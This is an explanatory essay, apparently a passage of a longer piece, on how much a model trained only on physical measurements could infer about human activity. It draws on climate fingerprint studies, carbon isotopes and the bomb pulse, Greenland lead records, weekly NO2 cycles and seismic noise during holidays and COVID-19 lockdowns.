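A formula with 2,592 weights can easily fit chance patterns in its training data, particularly when neighbouring cells have nearly the same weather. So the researchers used ridge regression, which minimises the prediction errors plus a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. The penalty keeps the weights small and tends to spread them smoothly over neighbouring cells. With a single signal pattern, regression without the penalty gives Hasselmann's formula, apart from an overall scale factor.

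The resulting weights make physical sense. They are larger over oceans than over land, and larger in the tropics than near the poles. The Arctic is warming very fast, but its temperature varies so much that it gets little weight. Part of the tropical Pacific also gets little weight because El Niño causes big temperature swings there from year to year.

Sippel and colleagues tested the formula on climate models they had left out of the training. Its typical error was 0.09 °C, 44% lower than using the day's plain global average. To find the range of natural variability, they applied the formula to simulated days from 1870 to 1950 and took the middle 95% of the results. This makes the test slightly harder to pass, because people and volcanoes may already have caused some of the warming in that period.

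Then they applied the formula to the real world, using an average of reanalyses (blends of observations and simulation). From 2001 to August 2019, 97.7% of days fell outside the natural range, including every day from late March 2012 onwards.

### What happens without the global average

Most of that result comes from the whole world being warmer, so Sippel and colleagues repeated the analysis without that overall warming. For each day, they subtracted the global average temperature from every grid cell. Each map then averages zero, whether the day is from 1900 or 2019.

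This directly tests the effect of deleting the obvious part of a human signal. Someone trying to hide global warming from a model would probably subtract the global average first.

Subtracting the global average temperature made detection much harder at first. With temperature alone, the typical error rose from 0.09 °C to 0.40 °C, which the researchers considered too large for a good test. So they added humidity over land, with its global average also subtracted, and the error fell to 0.22 °C.

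With this combination, 83.6% of days from 2001 onwards still fell outside the natural range, as did all but 3.5% of days since 2012.

The formula did this by using differences between places. Land warms faster than sea, and high latitudes warm quickly in summer. Warm air can hold more moisture, so humidity rises more in the tropics than near the poles. Many of the most useful comparisons were between neighbouring areas of land and sea, which share much of their weather. Subtracting one area's values from the other's removes the shared part, as with the two correlated thermometers.

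Deleting the global average removes one number from a map of 2,592, and all the differences between cells remain. If the errors follow a bell curve, an increase in error from 0.09 °C to 0.22 °C loses about 1.3 bits of information per day about the year's temperature. With temperature alone, the loss would have been about 2.2 bits. Adding a second kind of measurement therefore restored a good part of the lost information, even though its global average had also been deleted.

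The researchers also trained formulas to estimate how fast the Earth had been gaining heat over the previous decade, and the deletion hardly affected their accuracy. The typical error was 0.18 watts per square metre with the global average temperature left in, and 0.21 with both averages removed and humidity added. Someone who had checked only that the maps no longer showed a warming planet could easily have missed that the rate of heat gain could still be estimated from them.

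The test is limited as evidence about AI because Sippel and colleagues trained their formula on simulations in which they already knew the right answer for every day. A model trained only on the real maps would not have those answers, although the maps would still contain the differences between land and sea, which it could learn.

### What if the simulations underestimate natural variability?

The standard objection to fingerprint studies is that climate models may simulate too little natural variability. If so, an ordinary slow fluctuation could look like a human signal. In the example with two thermometers, the scaling factor was 2.7 standard errors above zero. If the true noise were twice as large, the factor would be only about 1.3 standard errors above zero, which is too few to count as a detection.

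An early study, *Detection of anthropogenic climate change using a fingerprint method*, put the chance that the recent warming was natural below 5%, but warned that this figure depended on an uncertain estimate of natural variability. That estimate came from 134 years of instrument readings and two simulations of 1,000 years each.

Scientists can check simulated variability against observations. Santer's group did this for the 1885 result and found no errors large enough to change the conclusion. But the observed record is short and already contains the human signal, so scientists can't use it to determine how large the slowest natural fluctuations are.

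The size of the signal is a better defence. Sippel and colleagues note that the 40-year warming trend in the troposphere had recently passed five standard deviations of estimated natural variability. Natural variability would have to be two and a half times as large as estimated to reduce that to two standard deviations. It would also have to produce the observed pattern, which includes cooling at every latitude in the upper stratosphere, where natural fluctuations look quite different.

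Sippel's group later designed a method to withstand this problem. In *Robust detection of forced warming*, they trained the weights to remain reliable even if natural fluctuations from decade to decade are much larger than the models simulate. The method protects only against the kind of variability that the researchers choose in advance, so it may not help if all the models share an error in some other pattern. However, comparisons with observations don't indicate a fundamental error in the main patterns.

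Model errors can also hide human influence. *Human emissions drive recent trends in North Pacific climate variations* (2025) links the recent behaviour of the Pacific Decadal Oscillation largely to human emissions. This oscillation is a slow change in the temperature of the North Pacific that contributes to drought in the western United States. Earlier work missed the link because climate models underestimate the ocean's response to outside influences. Keeping only the "natural" part of a climate record could therefore preserve some of the human signal.

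### What could a learner conclude from the record alone?

In all these studies, researchers had to supply the comparison, because there is no second Earth without human influence to measure. To simulate the climate with and without that influence, they need estimates of how much greenhouse gas and pollution people released and how people changed the land. Those estimates come largely from records of human activity, so they are outside labels, like the traffic lights in Barcelona.

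A measurement-only model trained on temperature records would have none of this, but it could still learn that recent maps look different from older ones, and it could probably estimate the year from a single day's map. Training would also favor learning the pattern of warming, because that would improve the model's predictions.

*Observed fingerprint of global warming exposes model biases in regional climate attribution* derives the pattern of human-caused warming from observations, without relying on simulations, and compares it with the simulated version. According to the German science news service idw, the two disagree in places such as the southeastern Pacific. In parts of the Southern Ocean and the North Atlantic, human-caused warming has not clearly emerged.

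It would be harder to use the model to show that the change isn't natural. Eighty years of early data contain only two separate 40-year trends, far too few to establish how large a natural trend can be. Control runs provide enough data by simulating thousands of years.

A capable model might get around it by learning physics. If its data also included carbon dioxide levels and infrared measurements, it could in principle infer that the gas cools the stratosphere and warms the ground. Jeevanjee reports that Cohen, Pincus and Polvani have now explained the size and shape of the stratospheric cooling with a small set of equations, so the task doesn't require a full climate simulator. The model could then build its own comparison world in which carbon dioxide had stayed constant.

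But a world with constant carbon dioxide isn't the same as a world without people. On an imaginary planet, underground coal seams could have caught fire by themselves in the nineteenth century and burned faster ever since. If they released the same gases as human industry, at the same rate and in the same places, they would leave the same temperature record. Scientists could use carbon isotopes to tell that the extra carbon was fossil, but it would be fossil on both planets.

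Global temperatures give a model good evidence that something unusual is happening, and perhaps enough to estimate roughly how much fuel people have burned. They contain very little information about people's schedules, and even less about what people want or how to deceive them.

A developer could also accidentally include the missing comparison, a simulated world without human emissions, in a model's training data. Public archives of climate simulations include runs with human emissions and runs without them. A model trained on both could subtract one from the other to get the human signal with little weather variation left in it, even though the files contain no text or pictures of people.

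## What do isotopes and air chemistry record about people?

Temperature readings show warming but not its cause, while chemical measurements can help trace emissions to their sources. Carbon from coal has a slightly different isotopic makeup from carbon in living plants, smelting furnaces release lead, and car exhaust adds nitrogen dioxide, most of which disappears from the air within a day.

### Three kinds of carbon

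Isotopes of an element have the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons. Carbon-12 has six of each and makes up about 99% of natural carbon. Carbon-13 has one extra neutron and makes up nearly all the rest. Only about one carbon atom in a trillion is carbon-14, also called radiocarbon, which has two extra neutrons and is radioactive. Half of any sample of it decays in about 5,700 years.

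Carbon-14 decays, but cosmic rays keep replenishing it. They release neutrons in the upper atmosphere, and these react with nitrogen to make new carbon-14. It ends up in carbon dioxide (CO2), which plants absorb. Coal, oil and gas have been underground for millions of years, so their carbon-14 has decayed. They also contain less carbon-13 than air does, because they formed from plant material and photosynthesis takes up carbon-12 more readily.

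Burning fossil fuels dilutes carbon-13 and carbon-14 in the air. Scientists call this the Suess effect, after Hans Suess, who reported the dilution of carbon-14 in tree rings in 1955. Graven, Keeling and Rogelj write in *Changes to Carbon Isotopes in Atmospheric CO2 over the Industrial Era* that his finding was some of the first evidence that fossil fuels were strongly affecting atmospheric CO2. Long-term measurements of CO2 concentration had not yet begun.

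Chemists express isotope ratios as differences from a standard, in parts per thousand (‰). A sample without any carbon-14 is at −1,000‰. If air with 420 parts per million (ppm) of CO2 starts at 0‰ and picks up 1 ppm of fossil CO2, its new value is

(420 × 0 + 1 × (−1,000)) / 421 ≈ −2.4‰

Laboratories typically measure carbon-14 in air to within 2 or 3‰, so that extra 1 ppm is barely detectable in a single sample. It lowers the carbon-13 ratio by only about 0.04‰, but laboratories can measure that ratio to within 0.01 to 0.03‰.

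### Why the carbon must be fossil

Other things can lower either ratio, but few of them lower both.

| Cause | Carbon-14 ratio | Carbon-13 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Recent plants burn or rot | Little change | Falls |
| Volcanoes release CO2 | Falls | Little change |
| Deep ocean water releases CO2 | Falls | Little change |
| Fewer cosmic rays arrive | Falls | No change |
| Fossil fuels burn | Falls | Falls |

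In the real atmosphere, carbon-14 and carbon-13 both fell while CO2 rose. Graven and colleagues report that carbon-14 dropped by about 20‰ between 1850 and 1950, and carbon-13 by 1.8‰ between 1850 and 2015. The Sun also affects carbon-14, because its magnetic activity changes how many cosmic rays reach the Earth. But *A History of Solar Activity over Millennia* (2008) notes that by 1950 the Suess effect was about ten times as large as the effect of the Sun's 11-year cycle on the carbon-14 record.

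People who study the Sun regard the human signal as contamination and would like to subtract it to recover the natural record. But in 2008 the best models of the Suess effect still weren't accurate enough for precise work.

Isotopes show that the extra carbon came from old plant material, but not that people burned it. *Old carbon routed from land to the atmosphere by global river systems* describes one natural route by which old carbon reaches the air. A much larger natural release occurred about 56 million years ago, when carbon low in carbon-13 entered the air and oceans and the planet warmed by several degrees.

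*The Silurian Hypothesis* (2018) examines whether geologists could recognise a vanished industrial civilisation from traces like these. One clue is that people have released more than half a trillion tonnes of fossil carbon since the mid-eighteenth century, orders of magnitude faster than long-term natural sources do. Another clue is that fertiliser has changed the nitrogen isotopes in sediments far from any farm. But a planet where coal seams caught fire by themselves would have exactly the same carbon record as ours, including the speed of release.

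### How much fuel, and where?

CO2 rose from about 285 ppm in 1850 to 400 ppm in 2015. If the increase consisted entirely of fossil carbon that had stayed in the air, it would have lowered the carbon-14 ratio by about 290‰. In a simulation by Graven and colleagues that leaves out nuclear tests, the ratio falls only to −130‰. The drop is smaller because the oceans and plants take in some of the fossil carbon and return older carbon that still contains carbon-14.

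Carbon-13 provides similar evidence. *Variations of atmospheric 12CO2 and 13CO2 from the year 1000 to 2024* (2026) expresses the shift in the air's carbon-13 ratio as the difference between fossil carbon and pre-industrial air, multiplied by the fraction of atmospheric CO2 that is still fossil after exchange with other carbon reservoirs. Fossil carbon is about 19‰ below pre-industrial air, so a fall of 1.8‰ corresponds to a fraction of about 9%. A measurement-only model would need to learn how fast these exchanges happen before it could estimate how much fuel people had burned.

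It could locate the burning more easily. The carbon-14 ratio is now about 5‰ lower in the northern hemisphere than in the southern, which points to a source in the north. Scientists can do the same for a single city by comparing its air with cleaner air upwind:

fossil CO2 = C × (Δ₀ − Δ) / (Δ₀ + 1,000‰) + β

C is the city's CO2 concentration, Δ is its carbon-14 value and Δ₀ is the value upwind. β corrects for other influences, such as nuclear power stations, which release carbon-14 and can make the fossil contribution look smaller. With C at 421 ppm, Δ₀ at 0‰ and Δ at −2.4‰, the formula gives the same 1 ppm as the earlier calculation.

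Researchers have done this in Heidelberg since 1986, using a mountain station in the Swiss Alps for comparison. They found little change in the city's fossil CO2, in line with the reported trend in local emissions. A similar study's estimate for the whole United States agreed with the official figures but was well above some other estimates. So air samples can help check the fuel use a government reports, but this check requires reported figures to compare them with.

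The method doesn't work everywhere. *Tree ring width and isotope ratios show that high temperatures exceed pollution* compares pines in the centres and on the outskirts of Florence and Pisa. For 2018 to 2022, the carbon-14 in their wood was the same at all four sites and slightly higher than in clean Alpine air, so it didn't reveal the heavy traffic nearby.

### The bomb pulse

A hydrogen bomb also releases neutrons that turn nitrogen into carbon-14. The tests of the 1950s and early 1960s produced carbon-14 roughly a hundred times as fast as cosmic rays do. Graven and colleagues estimate that carbon-14 in the northern hemisphere's air peaked in 1964–65 at a yearly average of 835‰ above the standard, nearly twice its natural share.

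In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. The ratio peaked soon afterwards and has fallen ever since. The oceans and plants, rather than the treaty, account for most of the shape of the decline. *Lifetimes of Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide and Heat* (2026) puts the lifetime of bomb carbon in the air at about 20 years, and attributes about a quarter of the decline to dilution by fossil fuels. *Bomb radiocarbon evidence for strong global carbon uptake and turnover* (2024) uses the bomb carbon to study vegetation, and concludes that plants probably turn at least 80 billion tonnes of carbon a year into new growth, compared with the 43 to 76 billion that current models predict.

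The treaty's effect appears in the record as the point where the ratio stops rising and begins to fall. If the tests had gone on at a steady rate, the ratio would have levelled off at a high value instead of falling. From the record alone, a model could infer that something had been making carbon-14 very quickly and had mostly stopped by the mid-1960s.

A solar storm can also make carbon-14, but even one of the largest known from tree rings, around 774 CE, raised the ratio by only about 12‰. Storms also last for days, while nuclear testing added carbon-14 for years. The early bomb carbon was concentrated in the northern hemisphere, where most of the tests took place, whereas cosmic rays reach both hemispheres.

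The carbon-14 record does not show that the source stopped because of an agreement. The source could have run out of material or broken. Seismic data would help, because the treaty still allowed underground tests, which seismometers recorded. A model with both records could detect that the explosions had moved underground at about the time the carbon-14 stopped rising. A ban on one kind of test would explain that well, but so would a technical reason for preferring tunnels, and written history shows which explanation is right.

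The bomb pulse and the Suess effect also partly hide each other. *14C‐Age of Carbon Used to Grow Fine Roots Reflects Tree Carbon Status* reports that the growing-season carbon-14 value at a site in the Swiss Alps was −0.9‰ in 2019, almost exactly the global average for 1850. Someone who compared only those two values would conclude that nothing had happened, although people had nearly doubled the carbon-14 in the air and burned enough fossil fuel to pull the ratio, on its own, far below its natural level. By 2020 the value at the site had fallen to −5.4‰.

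Analysts of present-day pollution still have to allow for the bomb tests. *Reduction in Organic Aerosol from Coal Combustion is Partially Offset* uses carbon-14 to separate fossil from non-fossil carbon in Beijing's airborne particles around the time of a ban on burning coal. Wood burned today may come from trees that grew when the air contained extra carbon-14 from the tests, so the researchers had to assume that smoke from burning plants contains about 10% more carbon-14 than the standard. Without that correction, they would have attributed some of the carbon from coal to wood.

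### Roman silver in Greenland ice

Global carbon records blur events together over decades. Polar ice has finer time resolution because each year's snow buries the last, preserving the dust and pollution that fell with it.

Roman silver came mostly from lead ores. Smelting the ore at around 1,200 °C released some of the lead into the air, and the wind carried a little of it to Greenland. Historians had known this since the 1990s, but from only 18 samples covering nearly two thousand years.

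McConnell, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice indicates European emissions tracked plagues*, replaced those samples with an almost continuous record. They melted 423 metres of ice core a little at a time and took more than 21,000 precise lead readings, which gave them a resolution of about a month in Roman times. They dated the ice by counting annual layers, using chemicals that rise and fall with the seasons. They estimate the dates are accurate to one or two years, and the timing of volcanic eruptions in other cores supports this.

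Some of the lead in the ice was natural, so the researchers had to subtract it. They used the metal cerium to estimate how much lead had arrived in windblown dust. They assumed volcanoes contributed a constant amount, based on the cleanest 5% of years. On average, the ice contained 2.44 parts per trillion of lead, of which 0.93 came from dust and 0.33 from volcanoes. That leaves 1.18 parts per trillion, a little under half, as pollution.

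Pollution was almost four times as high during the Pax Romana, the stable first two centuries of the Roman Empire, as in the last decades of the Republic. It fell sharply when the Antonine plague arrived in 165 CE and stayed low for more than five hundred years. The lowest levels after 900 BCE came in the third century CE, a time of another great plague and a long political crisis.

*Pervasive Arctic lead pollution suggests substantial growth in medieval silver production* (McConnell, Chellman and colleagues, 2019) extended the record to 2010 with 13 cores from across the Arctic. Lead pollution rose 250- to 300-fold between the early Middle Ages and the 1970s, then fell by more than 80% after North America and Europe passed clean-air laws. Pollution also fell by half or more around the time of the Black Death. Lead levels rose and fell together in cores spread over nearly half the Arctic,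 so local snowfall can't explain the changes.

They also show roughly where the lead came from. A core from the Russian Arctic contains about eight times as much lead as those from northern Greenland. In wind simulations, a European source would produce a ratio between 2 and 12, while a source in southern China would produce one close to 1.

### How good is the match with wars and plagues?

The large changes are hard to dispute, but some of the small ones are less convincing. In the 2018 simulations, the lead reaching Greenland from a furnace with constant output still varies by 58% from year to year because winds and snowfall change. McConnell and colleagues reduce this variation to 22% by taking the median of each 11-year window. A fourfold rise is far outside that range, but a 30% dip isn't. The median also erases any isolated dip that lasts five years or less. So although the ice can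 be dated to within a year or two, the smoothed curve can't show what happened in a particular year.

Under the Republic, wars were so frequent in Spain, where many of the mines were, that some dips in lead would fall near one by chance. War also seems able to explain changes in either direction. Lead fell when the First Punic War broke out, supposedly because the war disrupted mining, and rose later in the war, supposedly because Carthage needed silver coins to pay its mercenaries. Both explanations may be right, but we can't test them using the ice. The case for the plagues is stronger because the drops were large and lasting, and because a similar drop followed the Black Death more than a thousand years later, though lead in northern Greenland had begun to decline decades before the Black Death arrived.

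The total amount of lead is also uncertain. In 2018 the group estimated that Roman smelting released about 1,100 tonnes a year, with an uncertainty of a factor of two. McConnell, Chellman and colleagues (2025) used three cores and newer simulations in *Pan-European atmospheric lead pollution, enhanced blood lead levels, and cognitive decline*, and estimated 3,000 to 4,200 tonnes. The relative changes are much more reliable because they don't depend on knowing exactly what share of the lead reaches the Arctic.

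That paper also concludes that lead in the air would have lowered the average IQ across most of the Roman Empire by 2.5 to 3 points. To get from the ice record to that figure, the researchers used a model of the winds to estimate how much lead people breathed in, and modern medical studies to estimate how that would affect a child's blood and IQ. The ice record alone doesn't show that lead harms people.

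### Which mines?

Lead has four stable isotopes, and the decay of uranium and thorium adds to three of them. Ores that formed at different times and from different rocks therefore contain different mixtures of these isotopes, which helps scientists trace lead to its source.

*Rise and spread of lead-silver metallurgy deciphered from peatland archives* (Delile, Dendievel and colleagues, 2026) compares lead from 19 European peat bogs with about 7,000 ore samples from known locations. The bog lead appears to have come mainly from ores in France, Germany and Britain, with only a weak contribution from southern Spain, although most accounts of Roman lead centre on Spain. Archaeologists have found plenty of evidence for Spanish mining, so Delile and colleagues don't conclude that it was unimportant. Bogs collect only the lead that the wind brings them, and most of that may have come from closer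 mines.

Without the ore samples, the isotopes would show that the lead came from several sources and that their shares changed over time, but not where the sources were. Even with the samples, the inferred origin can change. Archaeologists first concluded that a group of Roman lead ingots found in shipwrecks off southern France came from Spain. They later attributed the same ingots to southern France and then, as the collection of reference ores grew, to Germany.

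### A gas that follows the working week

None of these records is fast enough to show a weekend. Nitrogen dioxide (NO2) is. Engines, power stations and heating systems produce it, and the air removes it within hours. Beirle, Platt and colleagues (2003), in *Weekly cycle of NO2 by GOME measurements*, describe the amount N in the air with a simple equation:

dN/dt = E(t) − N/τ

E(t) is the rate of emission and τ is the average lifetime of the gas, about 6 hours in a German summer and 18 to 24 hours in winter. If emissions rise and fall smoothly every seven days, the equation implies that the gas retains this fraction of the relative swing:

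1 / √(1 + (2πτ/7)²), with τ in days

That comes to 98% in summer and about 79% in winter. For a substance with a lifetime of 20 years, like bomb carbon, it is about one part in 6,600. The working week affects both gases, but it is easy to see only in NO2.

Beirle and colleagues used six years of measurements from GOME, a satellite instrument that detects gases from the sunlight they absorb. They estimated the amount of NO2 in the stratosphere from measurements over the remote Pacific, then subtracted it to isolate the NO2 near the ground. In cities in the United States, Europe and Japan, NO2 levels were typically 25 to 50% lower on Sundays than on working days. In Israel, levels were lowest on Saturday, and in several Islamic cities they dipped slightly on Friday.

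Lightning, soil and wildfires also produce NO2, but NO2 levels have no weekly cycle in rural areas where these sources dominate. Burning coal seams wouldn't produce a weekly cycle either, so the cycle finally distinguishes our planet from the imaginary one. Average cloud cover over Germany was almost identical on Sundays and weekdays, so the cycle is unlikely to be caused by clouds hiding the gas.

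The satellite's orbit can cause a subtler error, a seven-day cycle in the data where none exists. The orbit repeats every 35 days, exactly five weeks, so the satellite always views a given place from the same few positions on Mondays and a different few on Tuesdays. This probably explains why Essen seemed unusually polluted on Tuesdays. But the error depends on where a city lies beneath the satellite's track, so it shouldn't give Chicago, Milan and Tokyo the same cleanest day.

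Chinese cities had no detectable weekly cycle in NO2, even though China has a weekend. Beirle and colleagues suggest that power stations and heavy industry, which run every day, produced most of the gas there. So the absence of a cycle doesn't show that people have no day of rest. *Satellites reveal changes in the NO2 weekly cycle over cities*, a later analysis by the Belgian space aeronomy institute (BIRA-IASB) using data from two newer satellite instruments, reports significant weekly cycles in 115 of 274 cities. The cycles had weakened in Europe and the United States and strengthened in places where emissions were growing quickly.

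A measurement-only model could find much of this without a calendar. It could detect that one group of cities has its minimum a day before another, and that a third has its minimum a day earlier still. Mapping the groups could also show that cities in the same region tend to have their minimum on the same day. These patterns are a fairly detailed trace of an institution, but the words "Sabbath" and "Sunday" come from outside the data, and so does the idea that the quiet day is a day of rest. The gas could look the same if a government had banned driving on one day a week to save fuel.

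## What do ground vibrations record about daily life?

A modern seismometer measures the ground's movement around 100 times a second, day and night. Its record therefore contains much finer detail about people's schedules than the NO2 measurements from a satellite such as GOME, which can reveal weekends but not lunch breaks because the satellite passes over a city at most about once a day. The seismometer also records the effects of ocean waves, wind and earthquakes.

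### Separating people from the sea

These sources shake the ground at the same time but mostly at different frequencies. Frequency is the number of vibrations per second, measured in hertz (Hz). Seismologists divide a record into segments, often an hour long, and calculate how much power each segment has at each frequency.

Ocean waves cause most ground vibration below about 1 Hz. Waves running into shallow water shake the seabed at their own frequency, about 0.05 to 0.1 Hz (Bin Abdul Rahman, Lythgoe and colleagues, 2024, *Characterization and spatiotemporal variations of ambient seismic noise in eastern Bangladesh*). Where waves of equal frequency meet head-on, they cause pressure changes at twice that frequency. Above 1 Hz, most vibration is what seismologists call cultural noise, which comes from traffic, machines and people.

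The boundary between human and natural vibrations isn't exact. One of the Bangladeshi stations is beside a large river and records extra vibration at about 5 Hz when it rains heavily. A daily rhythm doesn't prove that people are present either. *Multi-scale clustering and source separation of InSight mission seismic data* (2023) sorts vibrations recorded by a lander on Mars into groups and compares their timing with sunrise and sunset. Wind bursts and instrument glitches there depend on the time of day.

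Seismologists usually give changes in noise in decibels (dB). If the power goes from P₁ to P₂, the change is

10 × log₁₀(P₂ / P₁) dB

A drop of 10 dB leaves a tenth of the power, and a drop of 3 dB leaves about half. Some studies give the size of the movement, or amplitude, instead. Power is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so halving the amplitude cuts the power to a quarter, which is a drop of 6 dB.

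### Holidays, lunch breaks and clock changes

*COVID-19 societal response captured by seismic noise in China and Italy* (Xiao, Eilon and colleagues, 2020) uses twenty years of data from a seismic station in Enshi, a city of nearly 600,000 people in central China. Cultural noise there rose between 2000 and 2020, along with the province's economic output and its number of motor vehicles. This correlation is weak evidence by itself, because any two things that grow for twenty years will correlate, but the shorter patterns in the data are more convincing.

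In 2018, noise between 1.5 and 8 Hz fell by about 10 dB during the Lunar New Year holiday. It started to fall five or six days before the holiday and took two weeks to recover afterwards. On ordinary days, Enshi was busiest from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. in winter and from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. in summer, with a lull at noon all year.

Ground vibrations in Enshi had no clear weekly cycle. Neither did NO2 over Chinese cities, where the suggested reason is that industry runs every day. That explanation fits Enshi less well, because much of its noise comes from traffic. Xiao and colleagues conclude that work and other activity in Enshi continue all week.

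Chinese New Year moves between late January and late February but always falls on a new moon. A model trained only on physical measurements, including ground vibrations and tides, could learn that the quiet week around the holiday keeps in step with the Moon, because twenty years of agreement would be very hard to explain as coincidence. It would then have learned a rule of the Chinese calendar from data containing no mention of a calendar or a festival.

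In Milan's 2019 record, weekdays are noisy from about 5 a.m. to 11 p.m. and weekends are quieter. There are also lulls on Easter Monday, Liberation Day (25 April), the August holiday of Ferragosto and Christmas Day. Without a calendar, a single year of data would show that these days were unusually quiet, but not that they were holidays.

Milan's noise also shifted by an hour when the clocks changed in March and October. The shift was abrupt at frequencies between 10 and 40 Hz, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to trains and buses that run to a timetable. Sunrise in Milan moves by only about two minutes a day in late March, so people following the daylight wouldn't produce such a jump.

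The clock change is better evidence of an institution than the weekly cycle is. Many separate sources changed their timing by the same amount on the same day, so something must coordinate them. A model could infer this and predict the next change, but it couldn't identify whether a parliament or a religious authority had ordered the change.

### Which vibrations come from whom?

Xiao and colleagues assign different frequency bands to different activities, with evidence of very uneven strength.

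| Place and band | Suggested source | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Enshi, 10–20 Hz | Fast cars on the motorway | Direction, distance, traffic counts, road repairs |
| Enshi, 1.5–8 Hz | Factories, pedestrians and slow traffic | Earlier studies |
| Near Rome, 3–8 Hz | Factories and slow traffic | Similarity to Enshi |
| Near Rome, 1–2 Hz | Pedestrians | A drop at Christmas |

There is strong evidence that the daytime vibration comes from the motorway, which runs about 3 km southeast of the Enshi station. The vibration arrives from the southeast, and the band went quieter for six weeks in 2018 when repairs restricted access to the road. The band hardly changed during the Lunar New Year, but traffic on another stretch of the same motorway fell by only 31% that week, a drop of just 1.6 dB if noise power is proportional to traffic. All of this evidence except the direction and timing of the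 vibration depends on outside labels such as maps and traffic counts.

The evidence linking ground vibrations to pedestrians is much weaker. The researchers attributed the 1–2 Hz noise near Rome to pedestrians because it fell by about 5 dB at Christmas, when they expected fewer people on the streets. They then took a 6 dB fall during lockdown as a sign that there were fewer pedestrians. But shops, factories and roads are also quieter at Christmas, so the noise could have come from them instead.

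Footsteps are also hard to detect. In *Quantifying Urban Activities Using Nodal Seismometers in a Heterogeneous Urban Space*, Li, Nilot and colleagues (2023) detected runners in a Singapore park with a sensor 7 metres from the path, but they say that detecting walkers outdoors would need more work. The Italian station is in the suburbs, 20 km from Rome.

### The lockdowns of 2020

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments restricted movement at different, well-documented times, which gave seismologists something close to an experiment. *Global quieting of high-frequency seismic noise due to COVID-19 pandemic lockdown measures* (Lecocq, Hicks and colleagues, 2020) reports that noise fell by up to 50% and stayed lower for months. The study covered 268 stations in 117 countries, and 185 of them became significantly quieter. The quiet began in China in late January and reached Europe and the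 rest of the world in March and April.

Lecocq and his colleagues used frequencies between 4 and 14 Hz. Lecocq told Science News (2020) that oceans and weather have more influence on lower frequencies, while sediments absorb more of the higher ones. During the COVID-19 lockdown, even Sunday nights in New York's Central Park were 10% quieter than usual. Brogan (2020) reports in *COVID-19 lockdown causes 50% global reduction in human-linked Earth vibrations* that noise fell by half in Barbados, where flight data suggested that tourists had gone home in the weeks before the official lockdown.

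Noise levels correlated strongly with independent data on people's movements. Lecocq and colleagues conclude that seismology offers "an absolute, real-time estimate of human activities". "Absolute" seems too strong, because a seismometer measures vibration rather than the number of people. A lorry produces a stronger signal than a cyclist, and a nearby road produces a stronger signal than a distant one.

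In *COVID-19 lockdown and its latency in Northern Italy*, Piccinini, Giunchi and colleagues (2020) report that traffic in Florence fell by about 75%, but the amplitude of ground noise fell by only about 50%. They suggest that other human sources of noise kept going. That may be true, but the fall in traffic alone could explain the fall in noise. If every vehicle shakes the ground equally and independently, their powers add up, so the amplitude is proportional to the square root of the number of vehicles. A quarter of the traffic should then produce half the amplitude, which is about what the station recorded.

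Piccinini and colleagues mainly wanted to know how quickly ground vibrations weakened in northern Italy. Italy restricted movement nationwide on 10 March 2020 and closed businesses it considered non-strategic on 22 March. At a ski resort, where everything shut at once, the amplitude of the vibrations halved in the first week and was down by 71% in the fourth. In central Milan, it had fallen by only about 20% by the fourth week. Across the region's 78 stations, a consistent drop of more than 20% didn't appear until the third week.

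To explain the delay, the researchers compared the stations with census and employment data. Noise fell more where there were many non-strategic jobs and less where there were many strategic ones. But the researchers estimated both kinds of job near each station by scaling town totals with the same population ratio. The two estimates probably rise and fall together, so their effects are hard to separate. The effect of population also changed sign from week to week. A windstorm in the third week interfered too, by making parts of the region noisier.

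Many Italian factories could legally stay open until 22 March, so the slow decline doesn't show that Italians ignored the rules. No one could have found this explanation in the vibrations alone, because it depends on the category "strategic", which the government invented that month.

In *Two-step seismic noise reduction caused by COVID-19 induced reduction in social activity*, Yabe, Imanishi and Nishida (2020) studied seismic noise in Tokyo at 18 stations in shallow boreholes, most of them in school grounds. When schools closed at the beginning of March, noise above 20 Hz fell at six of the stations. Noise between 1 and 20 Hz fell much more widely about a month later, when the governor asked people to stay at home and the government declared a state of emergency.

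Higher frequencies fade faster with distance, so the first drop came from close to the sensors and the second from activity across the city. Yabe and colleagues found further evidence for this in ordinary weeks. At 4 Hz, the ratio of Monday's noise to Sunday's followed the same hourly pattern at every station, while at 13 Hz the difference between the two days varied from place to place. Without a map, a model could infer that something near six sensors had stopped a month before the rest of the city slowed down, but not that it was a school.

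The vibrations reflect what people do, which often differs from what governments tell them to do. Tokyo's noise began to recover in mid-May, before the emergency ended, and Enshi's rose by about 5 dB in two weeks in March while its lockdown was still in force. Beijing and Mudanjiang, in northeastern China, went quiet without any formal lockdown. Noise dropped suddenly both in Tokyo, where restrictions were only requests, and in Enshi, where they were orders. A model could detect that millions of people had changed their behaviour together, but not whether they were obeying a law, following advice or acting on their own fears.

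### Did people feel safer in cars?

On the Chinese island of Hainan, noise between 10 and 20 Hz recovered sooner than noise between 2 and 8 Hz. Xiao and colleagues suggest that people may have felt safe driving before they felt comfortable walking around. This explanation depends on the higher band representing fast cars and the lower band representing pedestrians.

The labels are uncertain, and other explanations would fit even if the labels were right. People may have had to drive to work while the shops and restaurants they usually walked to were still closed. Lorries may have returned before factories reopened, and factories also contribute to the lower band. The record contains only two recovery curves, so someone would need to know that a disease was spreading and that people wanted to avoid it to suggest fear as an explanation.

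Li and colleagues make a bolder claim of this kind about runners in Singapore, whom they identified by their step rate of 150 to 200 steps a minute. Weekend evening runs fell by about 30% after the lockdown eased, and they suggest that the drop on Sunday evenings reflects psychological strain before the working week. They also give a simpler explanation, that other entertainment had become available again. The vibrations fit either explanation, so a reader who prefers one must be relying on what they already believe about people.

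### Does distance or depth remove the signal?

Someone who wanted seismic data without people might use only remote or deeply buried stations. Ground absorbs vibrations as they travel, multiplying the amplitude by

e^(−πfr / Qv)

where f is the frequency, r the distance, v the speed of the wave and Q a number that is higher for ground that absorbs less. Take soft ground with v = 500 metres per second and Q = 20. After 1 km, a 5 Hz vibration keeps about a fifth of its amplitude, while a 50 Hz vibration keeps less than a millionth. Both also weaken as they spread out. So moving away from a city removes footsteps and individual cars long before it removes the general rumble.

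Burying a seismometer deep underground doesn't by itself remove the signal of human activity. In *Seismic monitoring of the Auckland Volcanic Field during New Zealand's COVID-19 lockdown*, van Wijk, Chamberlain and colleagues (2021) found that a sensor 380 metres beneath the city still recorded weekends and the lockdown. Its noise during lockdown closely followed phone data on trips to grocery shops and pharmacies, and the local shops and pharmacies were less than 2 km away. Another sensor, 371 metres down but on a peninsula outside the city, showed neither weekends nor the lockdown.

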